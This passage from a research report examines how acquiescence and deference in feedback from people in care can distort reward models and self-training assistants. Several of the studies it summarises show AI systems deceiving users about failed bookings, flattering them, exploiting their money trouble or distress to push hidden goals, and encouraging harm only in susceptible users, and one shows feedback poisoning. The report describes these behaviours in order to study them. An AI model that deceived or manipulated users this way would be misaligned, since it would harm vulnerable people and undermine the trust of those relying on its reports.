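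This is good evidence that modelling does little to improve the accuracy of people's scores on a balanced scale about a single subject. Correction may still help elsewhere. The simulations included no unbalanced scales, on which earlier research found that acquiescence does more damage. SENNA's developers also cite a study of Brazilian pupils in which correcting for acquiescence substantially strengthened the link between scores and outside criteria.

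### One belief or two?

A correction seems to have succeeded in a German study, *Psychometric re-evaluation of the locus of control short scale (IE-4)* (Petrowski, Duhm and colleagues, 2026). The study examined a questionnaire about locus of control, which is how far people believe they control what happens to them. Two of its four statements express a sense of control, such as "If I work hard, I will succeed". The other two express the opposite, such as "Fate often gets in the way of my plans". If the questionnaire measures one belief, people who agree with the first pair should disagree with the second.

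In a representative sample of 2,522 people, a model with one belief fitted badly, scoring 0.83 on the same index. Adding a random intercept raised the score to 0.995. Petrowski and colleagues concluded that acquiescence had made one belief look like two, and that the questionnaire is best treated as measuring a single belief.

However, a model with two separate beliefs and no acquiescence also scored 0.995. The misfit statistics, on which lower is better, were 10.58 for two beliefs and 10.62 for one belief plus acquiescence. Petrowski and colleagues had expected a near tie and had decided to prefer the single belief in that case because it is the simpler theory. That rule is reasonable, but the data don't show which explanation is correct.

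The published results imply that if there are two beliefs, their correlation is about −0.54. People who think that hard work pays would then be less likely than others to blame fate, but some would sincerely do both, quite plausibly because they believe in hard work and have also had terrible luck. If there is only one belief, agreeing with both statements is inconsistent, and the model attributes it to a tendency to agree, which accounts for about 11% to 16% of the variation in the answers to each statement. Both explanations predict almost the same correlations.

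The German result doesn't contradict the simulations, because it concerns the structure of the questionnaire, not the accuracy of individual scores. In the simulations, too, adding a random intercept restored the fit of a one-factor model. Because the German questionnaire has two statements worded in each direction, reversing the answers to one pair and adding up all four would also cancel a constant tendency to agree or disagree.

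The structure of survey answers still matters to a service deciding what to report. Santalla-Banderali and Alvarado cite research in which job satisfaction and dissatisfaction were more likely to look like separate things when researchers didn't control for acquiescence. A care provider could make the same mistake and present residents' "satisfaction" and "dissatisfaction" as two different findings in its annual report. The provider would learn of this possibility by modelling acquiescence, even if doing so left every resident's score unchanged.

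### Deference isn't a constant lean

These corrections usually assume that a person's lean is the same for every statement. Researchers who reuse an estimated lean on another occasion must also assume that it doesn't change with the setting. There are reasons to doubt both assumptions. Matikka and Vesala found that acquiescence varied more than threefold between pairs of questions. *Clusters of cultures*, a study of European survey answers, says acquiescence can result when an agreeable person meets a taxing questionnaire, which suggests that a person's lean may grow as the questions get harder. *Assessing Emotional Intelligence Abilities, Acquiescent and Extreme Responding in Situational Judgment Tests* argues that acquiescence can't be expected to affect all items in such tests equally.

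The lean toward agreeing may vary modestly between statements without mattering much. Nieto and colleagues cite simulations in which random-intercept analysis still recovered how strongly each statement reflected the opinion, even when the lean varied. Meiser and colleagues point out that their model can let some items be more sensitive to response styles than others, if a theory justifies it.

Deference is a bigger problem because it can push answers to opposite statements in opposite directions. If Colin's care worker is sitting beside him, he may agree more that staff listen and *less* that they ignore him. Writing *d* for the size of this shift, and leaving out the errors, his answers become

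$$y_{\text{listen}} = 3 + t + a + d, \qquad y_{\text{ignore}} = 3 - t + a - d$$

Half the difference between them is now *t* + *d*. The lean still cancels, but the deference doesn't, because it changes his answers exactly as a better opinion of the staff would:

| Colin's situation | "Staff listen to me" | "Staff ignore me" | Corrected score | Estimated lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answers | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
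| Leans towards agreement by 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | +1 |
| Defers to his care worker by 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

When Colin defers, his answers are perfectly consistent, so the correction detects no bias and produces a score that is one point too high. Adding more reversed statements about the staff would give the same result. Estimating his lean from other subjects, such as food or television, would not help either, because he may have no reason to flatter his care worker about those. An estimate made when he was alone would also miss the deference.

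To estimate *d*, researchers need to know who was listening, and they need answers given in different company by the same people or by randomly assigned groups. The Dutch experiment had such groups, and the presence of a care worker raised the average score by about 0.39 points. A service could subtract 0.39 from every score given beside a care worker, which would make the average comparable with that of residents who answered alone. But if half the residents had raised their scores by 0.78 and the others hadn't changed theirs, every corrected score would differ by 0.39 from the score that resident would have given alone. Residents who had answered frankly in front of their care worker would look more critical than they were.

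## Can rater data for reward models be corrected?

Colin's care worker can influence his survey answers in ways that no calculation from those answers would reveal. Developers training a reward model can ask one person to choose between two replies to the same request, an option most surveys lack. Any goodwill he extends equally to both replies then doesn't affect his choice.

### When a lean cancels

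Suppose a resident adds the same amount, *a*, to the reward he sees in any reply. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that he prefers A to B is then

$$\sigma\big([r(A)+a]-[r(B)+a]\big)=\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big)$$

and *a* has vanished. With a thumbs-up button he judges one reply at a time, and the probability that he approves A is σ(*r*(A) + *a*). If the reward is 0, a neutral person approves half the time and someone with a lean of 2 approves 88% of the time. A single approval doesn't show whether it came from the reply or the lean.

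This can lead a company to choose the worse product. Imagine that people who live independently approve version A of an assistant 60% of the time and version B 70% of the time, while residents of care homes approve both 90% of the time. Version A happens to come with the tablets that care homes buy, so residents supply most of its ratings:

| | Approval by independent users | Approval by residents | Share of ratings from residents | Overall approval |
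|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 60% | 90% | 80% | 84% |
| Version B | 70% | 90% | 20% | 74% |

Version A wins by 10 points, although neither group rates it higher. If the company had assigned the versions at random and half of the raters were residents, A would have scored 75% and B 80%. The order would be right, but the gap would be only half as large as it is among independent users. Comparing the versions within each group would show the full gap, but the company would have to know which raters live in care. The tie among residents doesn't mean that the versions serve them equally well, because residents may approve of both for reasons unrelated to quality.

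The same error can occur in a reward model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from all users. If the wording of a request reveals that it came from a resident, the model can learn to associate the extra approval with the request, which is the same for all the replies it later compares. Otherwise it will associate the approval with whatever distinguishes version A's replies, such as a cheerful tone.

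Some researchers adjust for each rater separately. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, gives every rater a straight line that converts the reward model's score into that person's score:

$$s_{ji} = \alpha_j\, r_i + \beta_j + \varepsilon_{ji}$$

Here *s<sub>ji</sub>* is rater *j*'s score out of 100 for reply *i*, and *r<sub>i</sub>* is the reward model's score. The offset *β<sub>j</sub>* is how generous the rater is, the slope *α<sub>j</sub>* is how strongly they react to quality, and *ε<sub>ji</sub>* is random error. Most people give few ratings, so Raj pulls each person's slope and offset towards the average for all raters. The estimate from a person's own ratings gets a weight of τ²/(τ² + *V*), where τ² is how much raters truly differ and *V* is how uncertain the estimate is. If τ² and *V* are equal, the result is halfway between that estimate and the average.

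Raj tested this on PRISM, a public dataset of people's scores for AI replies. The adjustment cut the typical error in predicting the scores of 1,394 raters from 25.5 points to 23.3, but the reward model still ranked 68.34% of pairs correctly. Raj proves that the ranking accuracy couldn't change, because adjusting scores along a line with a positive slope keeps any two replies in the same order.

A resident who gives everything 90 would get an offset near 90 and a slope near zero. These would predict his next score very well without showing which reply was better for him. A developer also couldn't look up the right offset for "residents". Raj checked six background traits, including age and education, and found that only gender was reliably related to the offsets, accounting for less than 2% of their variation.

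These adjustments treat a person's bias as fixed. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in a rater's state during annotation distort the labels. A rater who approves more readily when tired would need a different offset by the evening.

### What a polite approval is worth

Suppose residents approve 95% of good replies and 85% of bad ones. If a reply is equally likely to be good or bad beforehand, the chance that it is good after one rating is

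$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{approval})=\frac{0.95}{0.95+0.85}\approx 0.53,\qquad P(\text{good}\mid\text{disapproval})=\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.15}=0.25$$

A resident's approval barely raises the odds that a reply is good, and it would take about ten independent approvals to cancel out one disapproval. Still, a disapproval doesn't prove that a reply is bad. If 90% of replies are good to begin with, one that a resident disapproves of still has a 75% chance of being good.

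Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to train on labels like these. A model learns by reducing a *loss*, which is a penalty for poor predictions. Write *L*<sub>good</sub> for the loss the model should get when the reply is truly good and *L*<sub>bad</sub> for the loss when it is truly bad. The developers see only approvals and disapprovals, so they need substitute losses, *U* for an approval and *V* for a disapproval, that average out to the correct loss in both cases:

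$$0.95\,U+0.05\,V=L_{\text{good}},\qquad 0.85\,U+0.15\,V=L_{\text{bad}}$$

Multiplying the first equation by three and subtracting the second removes *V* and leaves 2*U* = 3*L*<sub>good</sub> − *L*<sub>bad</sub>. Substituting *U* back gives *V*:

$$U=1.5\,L_{\text{good}}-0.5\,L_{\text{bad}},\qquad V=9.5\,L_{\text{bad}}-8.5\,L_{\text{good}}$$

An approval therefore counts as 1.5 good replies minus 0.5 of a bad one, and a disapproval counts as 9.5 bad replies minus 8.5 good ones. For a reply that is truly good, the weight on *L*<sub>good</sub> averages 0.95 × 1.5 − 0.05 × 8.5 = 1, and the weight on *L*<sub>bad</sub> averages 0.

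The weights are large because Natarajan and colleagues' general formula divides by 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. Here, residents reject 5% of good replies and approve 85% of bad ones, so the divisor is 0.10. If the error rates added up to 1, residents would approve good and bad replies equally often, and no correction could work.

Large weights also magnify chance variation. Suppose half of an assistant's replies are good and a developer wants to estimate that share to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The developer would need about 96 cases if they checked what actually happened, but about 3,460 if they used corrected ratings.

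Natarajan and colleagues tested the correction by flipping labels in six standard datasets. On one called Heart, accuracy was 83% when they flipped a fifth of the labels in each class, but 57% when they flipped two-fifths, barely better than always guessing the more common class. On another dataset, accuracy fell only from 88% to 83%. Even with two-fifths of the labels flipped, the error rates for the two classes added up to 0.8, less than the 0.9 assumed for the residents.

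Getting the rates wrong matters too. If residents really approve 90% of bad replies, instead of 85%, the average corrected loss for a bad reply becomes

$$0.90\,U+0.10\,V=0.5\,L_{\text{good}}+0.5\,L_{\text{bad}}$$

A five-point error in one rate would train the reward model to treat every bad reply as half good. Natarajan and colleagues say their methods are fairly robust to misstated rates, but they tested this only with true error rates of 0%, 20% and 40% in both classes, where the divisor is at least twice as large as it is here.

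### A false-approval rate that varies

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same correction to rewards from an automatic checker of maths answers. With the residents' rates, an approval would be worth (1 − 0.85)/0.10 = 1.5 and a disapproval would be worth (0 − 0.85)/0.10 = −8.5.

Cai and colleagues point out that a common training method cancels the correction. The method samples several replies to one request, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides by the spread. If residents approve nine of ten replies, each approval ends up worth 0.33 and the disapproval −3, whether the developer starts from the original rewards of 1 and 0 or the corrected rewards of 1.5 and −8.5. Cai and colleagues therefore bypass this normalization.

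This correction does little when the error rates are constant. If residents approve 95% of good replies and 85% of bad ones, good replies already get more approvals, so training on the raw ratings still pushes the reward model in the right direction, though weakly. Correction is more useful for combining ratings from groups with different error rates, such as the independent users and the residents.

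The greater danger is that people approve some bad replies more readily than others. Suppose residents approve 95% of real successes, 96% of failures that come with a cheerful confirmation, and 74% of failures that the assistant admits to, so that the average for failures is still 85%. The corrected reward then averages 1 for a real success, (0.96 − 0.85)/0.10 = 1.1 for a cheerful failure, and −1.1 for an admitted failure. Cheerful failures already scored higher than successes in the raw approvals, and the correction makes that gap ten times bigger.

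Cai and colleagues acknowledge that errors can depend on content. They cite research in which AI checkers accepted between 35% and 67% of wrong answers that began with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step. Their corrections still helped when they broke the assumption that error rates are constant. This is encouraging, but they tested it on maths, with a checker instead of a person.

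### Checking a sample of outcomes

To use the correction, a developer must know how often these particular people approve good replies and how often they approve bad ones, and whether either rate changes with the task, the tone of the reply or who is in the room. A developer can't work this out from the ratings alone. For example, residents would approve 90% of replies overall if half the replies were good and they approved 95% of the good ones and 85% of the bad ones. They would also approve 90% if three-quarters of the replies were good and they approved 95% of the good ones and 75% of the bad ones.

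Independently verified outcomes can supply the missing rates. For the tablet in the supported-living home, someone could compare each booking in a random sample with what the resident had asked for. If 200 of 1,000 bookings were wrong and residents had approved 170 of those, the false-approval rate would be 85%.

The margin of error on that estimate is about 5 percentage points either way, which is enough to make bad replies look half good. Narrowing it to 1 point would take about 4,900 verified failures. A service would have to repeat the estimate for each kind of task with a different rate, and it couldn't do this for questions of taste because there is no booking to check.

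The sample must not depend on complaints. Failures found through complaints are ones somebody disapproved of, so using only those would make false approvals look rare. To estimate how many correct answers their checker missed, Cai and colleagues send a random share of the answers it rejected to a second checker, then scale up the number of mistakes the second checker finds. A service could do the same with approvals. If it rechecked a random tenth of them and found 17 failures, it would estimate 170 in all.

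Researchers can measure how often raters approve wrong answers more quickly by planting errors than by waiting for them to occur. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed 2,784 paid online annotators ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table, the researchers placed a figure they had chosen themselves but presented as "according to the AI". The annotators had to say whether it was correct. Since the researchers knew the right answers, they could count every false approval.

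Annotators wrongly accepted about 18% of figures with a misspelling or an invented value, 23% of those taken from the wrong year or category, and 69% of those that broke the accounting rules. A single false-approval rate would fit none of these well, and if it were used to correct the ratings, the mistakes that are hardest to notice would do the most damage to the training data. For example, if annotators had approved 90% of correct figures, a correction based on the average false-approval rate of about 33% would estimate that 63% of the rule-breaking figures were correct.

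Beck and colleagues also found that people rejected fewer figures if they had to type in a correction each time. A thumbs-down button that opens a form asking what went wrong will probably discourage complaints in the same way. Among the 1,230 annotators who had completed a survey about AI a week earlier, those with a more favourable view of AI accepted more of the wrong figures. Neither a bonus for the most accurate tenth of annotators nor starting with three wrong figures in a row made a meaningful difference.

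The link with attitudes suggests that some annotators deferred to the AI, but nobody did the task without an AI figure, so the experiment can't show how many mistakes people would have made on their own. Someone who doesn't know the accounting rules could easily get the same figure wrong unaided. These annotators could also stop whenever they liked, and the AI didn't control when they could go out.

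### Filtering out inconsistent raters

Natarajan and colleagues' correction assumes that a reply is truly good or bad and that the label is sometimes wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some ratings reflect no opinion, so there is nothing to correct them to. They searched PRISM for people who had scored an identical reply to the same message more than once, and found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave an ordinary greeting 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They judged 25 of the 44 cases to be non-attitudes, because the exchange gave people no plausible reason to have a preference.

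These cases prove that such ratings exist, but not that they are common. A broader count found 136 conflicting pairs, but the two replies differed in about half of them, so those replies may have deserved different scores.

A second test used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various requests. Three pairs of requests had the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two versions of a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls.

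Ghafouri and colleagues measured each rater's consistency by comparing how much their harm ratings varied within a topic, such as privacy or self-harm, with how much they varied across randomly chosen requests. They split the raters at the median consistency and simulated panels of five, which labelled a request harmful if most members rated it above 50. According to their summary, filtering out the inconsistent raters changed the majority label for 18.6% of requests and shifted the average rating by 13.2 points.

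Both figures are less dramatic than they sound. The 13.2 points are the gap between the consistent and inconsistent halves, which are about the same size, so dropping one would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. In the detailed results, 17 labels flipped when panels contained only consistent raters, but 11 also flipped when panels contained only inconsistent ones. With panels of only five, some close decisions would presumably have flipped even if the researchers had dropped a random half of the raters. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering improves a reward model.

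Filtering changes whose views count. More inconsistent raters tended to see less harm (a correlation of −0.65), so the filter mainly removes permissive people. Some of them may have been careless, but others may have had a coherent view that the measure doesn't capture. For example, someone who judges requests by the asker's apparent motive, whatever the topic, will give ratings that vary as much within a topic as across topics, and so will look inconsistent.

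Age, education, income, politics and similar traits predicted inconsistency very poorly, which is some reassurance that the filter wouldn't remove a whole demographic group. But the analysis included only 97 raters and didn't look at disability.

A consistency filter could easily remove people with intellectual disabilities at a higher rate than other raters. Kooijmans's participants sometimes contradicted themselves because they misread a negatively worded statement, even though they had a clear opinion. Suppose 50 of 1,000 raters live in supported housing, and the filter removes 40% of them and 10% of everyone else. Their share falls from 5% to 3.4%. If they are the raters who most need short replies, the reward model gets less evidence that short replies are good.

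Filtering for consistency would also keep residents who always defer. A resident who approves everything will pass any test that repeats a question, while a confused resident who is trying to be honest may fail it. The filter may therefore increase the share of deferential answers in the data.

Some inconsistency is normal even when people care about the answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared replies to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later and favoured the same reply 68% of the time (74% for strong preferences and 59% for slight ones). If a person has a stable preference and expresses it correctly with the same probability each time, and the errors are independent, 68% agreement implies that this probability is 80% (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68).

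The researchers then evaluated their reward model only on the 291 of 673 preferences that were strong. This makes the test more reliable but excludes anyone who never likes to say "much better". Giving inconsistent ratings less weight, which Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest, would discard less data but would still favour the resident who approves everything.

### A taste for agreement in existing datasets

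Raters may also prefer replies that agree with the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured this in three datasets of human choices between AI replies. An AI grader scored how far each reply challenged or endorsed the user's claims. The grader matched the majority verdict of three human raters on 92% of 299 test replies.

| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred reply agreed more | Equal | Preferred reply agreed less | Difference (points) |
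|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

When the two replies in HH-RLHF differed in how much they agreed with the user, people chose the one that agreed more about 59% of the time. This mild preference is often sensible, since a reply should agree with a user who is right. For valid factual claims, the difference was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

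When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the difference was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Visitors to Chatbot Arena's public website thus often rewarded agreement that they should have marked down, while Community Alignment's annotators, who were recruited to represent diverse values, slightly penalised it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the results weaken the simple story that human feedback teaches models to flatter. They recommend recruiting more representative raters and rebalancing the data so that models aren't rewarded for agreeing with users who needed correcting.

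Rebalancing the users' claims should help correct for raters who like being agreed with, but it wouldn't detect a rater who agrees with the assistant. If such a rater goes along with whichever reply appears first, his choices may have no connection with how agreeable the replies are, and rebalancing would leave his false approvals in place.

### Simulated raters

Developers sometimes replace human raters with language models, which can answer the same question repeatedly without the effects of fatigue. Developers could in principle use these simulated raters to measure how much acquiescence damages a reward model, but only if the simulated answers show the same pattern of acquiescence as people's answers.

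Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral question offered two options, such as "valid" or "void". Other versions asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, and whether it *disagreed*. In English, all five models gave the negative answer more often to the plain yes/no question than to the neutral one. Four of the five also answered "no" to the "disagree" question more often than they chose the negative option in the neutral version. Braun concludes that the models lean towards answering "no", whether that signals agreement or disagreement. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

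His published counts support a different conclusion about the reversed pair. A consistent model that considers a clause valid should say yes to "agree" and no to "disagree", so the two rates of yes should add up to 100%. Anything above that is the excess of double yeses over double noes, the same measure as for the residents who were asked whether they were happy and whether they were sad:

| Model | Yes to "Do you agree?" | Yes to "Do you disagree?" | Excess of yes (points, before rounding) |
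|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | +26 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | +20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | +28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | +30 |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | −2 |

By this measure, four of the models lean towards yes and GPT-4o hardly does. The extra noes to the plain yes/no question may have another cause. The neutral question always put the positive option first, and the models may have favoured the first option. Braun tried only one wording of each question, and developers have since replaced all five models. But he is right to doubt that such models can substitute for survey respondents. He cites an estimate of about 10% for the effect of acquiescence in human surveys, and the effect in the models in the table ranges from none to three times that.

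Simulated raters differ from people in other ways. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), every language model flagged hate speech more readily than the median human rater, and models from the same company could differ greatly. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an AI judge that could see a user's personal details predicted the user's choice only 59.6% of the time. It also picked personalised replies much more often than the users did.

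A developer could instruct a model to imitate a deferential resident and approve 85% of bad replies. This would be a reasonable way to test whether a correction works when the error rates are known, but it can't show what the real rates are, because the developer chose the figure. Measuring them requires real residents to rate replies whose quality somebody has checked.

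## What happens when an assistant keeps learning from polite approval?

A false approval does limited harm if developers train on it once, because they can clean the data and start again. An assistant that trains on its own work every night is harder to correct, because each night's training changes the next day's work, which it then trains on. Researchers have run this loop with simulated users, and companies have run it with real ones. None of the experiments used people in care or custody, so applying the results to the man with the tablet requires some inference.

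### A shopping assistant with nightly lessons

Kongsilp tested such a loop in 127 simulated runs, the longest lasting a year. In most of them the assistant was a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, small enough for a phone, working in a simulated online shop with 1,000 products. Every day it attempted 30 requests, such as men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge then chose which attempts to keep as lessons. At night the software trained a small add-on to the model on those and other recent lessons. Kongsilp measured the assistant's progress on 50 requests it never practised, using a score out of 100 for how well its purchases matched the requests.

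The first experiment compared different judges over 14 days:

| Who chose the lessons | What the choice depended on | Average exam score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark (an upper bound) | Whether the purchase really matched the request | 63 |
| A fixed rule | The user's verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The assistant | Its own record of the attempt | 27 |
| The assistant | The same record and the user's words | 23 |
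| Nobody (no training) | | 14 |

The assistants that judged themselves did well at first, averaging 55 by day 7 without the user's words and 45 with them, but they then lost most of the gain. Kongsilp ran five more assistants with the user's words for a year, and they finished with an average of 5, well below an untrained model. A single upper-bound run finished the year at 61. The comparison is not clean, because with every judge except the benchmark, the assistant also got a second try at failed requests and trained on the results.

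The fixed rule accepted at most seven attempts per run in two weeks, none of them failures, yet three of its five runs reached 54 or more. So few lessons were enough because the assistant mainly had to learn to complete a purchase. It bought something in 19% of exam tasks before training and in 99% after 14 days with the benchmark as judge, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. A subtler skill might need many more lessons and might not collapse so suddenly.

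### Polite give-ups

Kongsilp next gave the choice of lessons to a separate reader, a second small model that sees the request, the user's next move and the user's words, but never the purchase. The reader accepts an attempt, rejects it or abstains. It doesn't change during a run, so the assistant's training can't make it more lenient. Kongsilp built three versions, each meant to fix a weakness in the one before:

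| Reader | How it worked | Simulated users | Scores on day 14 (five runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Learned mostly from one dataset's satisfaction labels | Said plainly whether the purchase was right | Four at 34 to 59, one at 6 |
| Second | Learned from a larger model's scores for 47,800 reactions | Reacted more as people do, and often gave up politely | Two at 55 and 57, three collapsed |
| Third | First asked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and scored it only if so | The same as for the second | Four at 53 to 60, one at 0 |

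The second reader scored politeness as approval. The simulated user was set to give up about half the time when the assistant bought nothing. The shopper who wanted loafers got none, said that was "perfectly fine", thanked the assistant for trying, and left. The reader gave this its top score, and the failed attempt became a lesson. Three of the five runs each accepted one to three of these failures as lessons on the first night and scored between 0 and 3 the next morning.

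The three runs that collapsed never recovered. An assistant that buys nothing gets no real approval, so it can learn only from more polite give-ups. Failed attempts made up at least 96% of what those runs learned from. The training also magnified each mistake because it counted every step of an attempt separately, and a failed attempt could run to 15 steps while a successful one took three or four. When Kongsilp gave every attempt equal weight and waited for five lessons before training, two of five runs still collapsed.

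The risk of false lessons was greatest on the first night, when the assistant was still bad at its job. Before training, it ran out of steps without buying anything in about 80% of exam tasks. If practice went the same way, about 24 of the first day's 30 attempts bought nothing, and about 12 of those ended in a polite give-up. In a separate test on recorded reactions, the second reader mistook 15.8% of give-ups and polite complaints for success. At that rate, the first night would produce roughly two false lessons. An assistant that has learned to buy things gets far fewer give-ups, so there are fewer to misread.

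The third reader mistook only 1.0% of the same reactions for success. At that rate, about one run in nine would still learn a false lesson on the first night, so the chance of at least one in five runs doing so is 45%. One of the five runs did, and it stayed at 0 for all 60 days.

Of the 20 runs that used a reader, seven learned from a failure on the first night, and six of those seven had final scores of 0 to 3. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it never accepted a lesson. This is better evidence than Kongsilp's correlation of −0.81 between a run's share of failed lessons and its final score. That correlation is partly circular, because a collapsed assistant can only produce failures.

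Because the third reader was cautious, it recognised only 59% of plain acceptances, compared with 70% for the second reader, and its runs kept about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 in the upper-bound runs. The four good runs stayed near the upper bound for two weeks, then fell to between 36 and 44 on day 30 and between 9 and 22 on day 60. By then the third reader was no better than letting the assistant judge itself, although at most 10% of the four runs' lessons were failures.

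Nobody knows why they faded. The most obvious explanation is too few lessons, but runs with the first reader had even fewer and mostly kept their gains, at least for the 14 days those runs lasted. Kongsilp suggests giving an upper-bound run only two lessons a day to see whether it fades too.

The third reader's success is also less independent than it looks. Kongsilp built it after seeing the second one fail, and its labelling guide contains an example almost identical to the loafers shopper's farewell. Decentralized Science, which funded the work, owns the intellectual property but has released the data and code for others to check.

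### Sincere thanks for an unseen failure

In the shop, the simulated user always knew what the assistant had bought. Kongsilp's last experiment used a customer-service benchmark in which the assistant changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer, played by another language model, can't see. Each assistant handled 30 airline and retail conversations a day for 30 days, and the third reader judged each conversation by how the customer ended it.

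One customer asked to cancel all their upcoming flights. The assistant didn't complete the task, but the customer said that was perfect and all they needed. The reader correctly classified this as approval, with near certainty. Overall, in 80% of the conversations the reader accepted, the assistant had failed and the customer had thanked it.

The loafers shopper and the airline customer both thanked the assistant after it failed, but the two cases need different remedies. The shopper knew he had no loafers, and a more careful reader could tell that he was thanking the assistant for its effort. The airline customer believed the flights were cancelled, so even a perfect reader would have taken the thanks as a sign of success, and only a check of the database could have caught the mistake.

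Before any training, the reader accepted 50% of successful retail conversations and 6% of failed ones, so its approval was a useful signal of success. For the airline, it accepted 6% of the successes and 30% of the failures, so its approval was misleading. One likely reason is that some airline tasks require the assistant to refuse the request, and customers may be more pleased when it wrongly grants a request than when it correctly refuses one.

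With a larger, 1.7-billion-parameter model, the runs that learned from customers' reactions fell from 25% to 2% on airline tasks, while those that learned from the true outcomes rose from 28% to 35%. Across all exam tasks, the runs that learned from true outcomes fell from 23% to 13%, possibly because about three-quarters of their lessons came from the airline. The runs that learned from reactions ended at 4% overall, but with three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% isn't statistically significant. The smaller model kept its airline and retail scores, apparently because it learned from only about two conversations a day.

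Deference would be a third case. Suppose the man notices the optician's appointment and says "Perfect, thank you" because his support worker is listening. He knows about the failure, unlike the airline customer, and he gives a clear verdict, unlike the loafers shopper. Anyone judging by his reaction would accept that verdict. Kongsilp's simulated shoppers never did this, because their instructions forbade praising an assistant that had bought nothing or the wrong kind of product.

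### Harm aimed at the few who approve of it

Williams and colleagues showed in 2024 that training on approval can teach an assistant to treat some users worse than others. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained to behave safely, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users talked to the assistant as if it were a therapist about a temptation such as drugs or violence. Users whose background notes suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the assistant approved of replies that encouraged them to give in, while the rest approved of sound advice.

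When only 2% of the users were susceptible, the assistant still learned to encourage those users while advising the others properly. It did the same when the background notes didn't call the susceptible users gullible, so it could tell them apart by other cues.

Some invented numbers show why so small a minority can matter. Suppose 80% of ordinary users and 40% of susceptible users approve of sound advice, while 20% of ordinary users and 90% of susceptible users approve of encouragement:

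| What the assistant does | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 79.2% |
| Encourages everyone | 21.4% |
| Encourages only the susceptible 2% | 80.2% |

If the assistant couldn't tell the two groups apart, the ratings from the 98% would outweigh those from the 2%. Once it can, the majority's ratings no longer protect the minority, because they concern different conversations. A company that tracked only overall approval would see a one-point improvement.

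Williams and colleagues mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but this didn't reduce the harm by much. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. That helped in some settings, but in the booking setting it changed the type of deception. The assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and began to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often didn't detect problems in the harmful models, and adding the safety examples improved some models' scores on these tests without making the models much safer.

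These users were also language models, instructed to give the kind of feedback that Williams and colleagues worried about. The experiments therefore show how training on such feedback affects a model, but not how many people give it.

### What later tests have added

The closest evidence from real people concerns paid annotators. Wen and colleagues, cited by Williams and colleagues, found that training on human feedback can teach a model to persuade people that its wrong answers to factual and coding questions are right. No published experiment seems to have repeatedly retrained an assistant on approval from people who depend on others for care.

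*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 15 current models would exploit a customer's weakness if the company running them gave them a hidden goal. In one scenario, an airline customer short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a goal, the model recommended the refund every time. When told to promote the voucher, it recommended it because money was tight. Fourteen of the models pushed their company's goal, and 12 used the customer's distress or money trouble to do it.

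Among the nine models with openly available weights, a customer's mention of money trouble raised the rate of such exploitation by 10.4 percentage points, compared with saying that money was no problem. Anxiety raised it by 6.7 points. But customers who said they didn't understand the subject fared slightly better than those who said they did, and having nobody to talk to made no difference. The results therefore don't suggest that every vulnerability leads to more exploitation, and those last two are probably the closest to the situation of many people in care. The models were also following instructions, whereas Williams and colleagues' model had learned the behaviour from ratings.

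Jiang and colleagues also describe an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which people took advice from assistants with hidden goals. Participants' odds of choosing the worse option rose at least fivefold, yet they still rated the assistants as helpful. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measured manipulation among participants in the United States, Britain and India. Neither experiment trained a model on the participants' ratings.

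Other recent work on learning after release mostly doesn't account for politeness. *Learning on the Job* (2026) gives agents a correct verdict after every task and compares this to "a customer confirming resolution", but Kongsilp's airline customer gave that confirmation wrongly. *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (2026) tests personal assistants with 20% of the feedback reversed at random. Random reversals are as likely to turn praise into blame as blame into praise, so they don't resemble the feedback of a resident who approves of nearly everything.

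*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a few hundred rated conversations were enough to change what a shared model told other people. Those ratings were a deliberate attack, but the result strengthens the worry that a modest number of consistent ratings can influence a model.

### Thumbs, hearts and code edits

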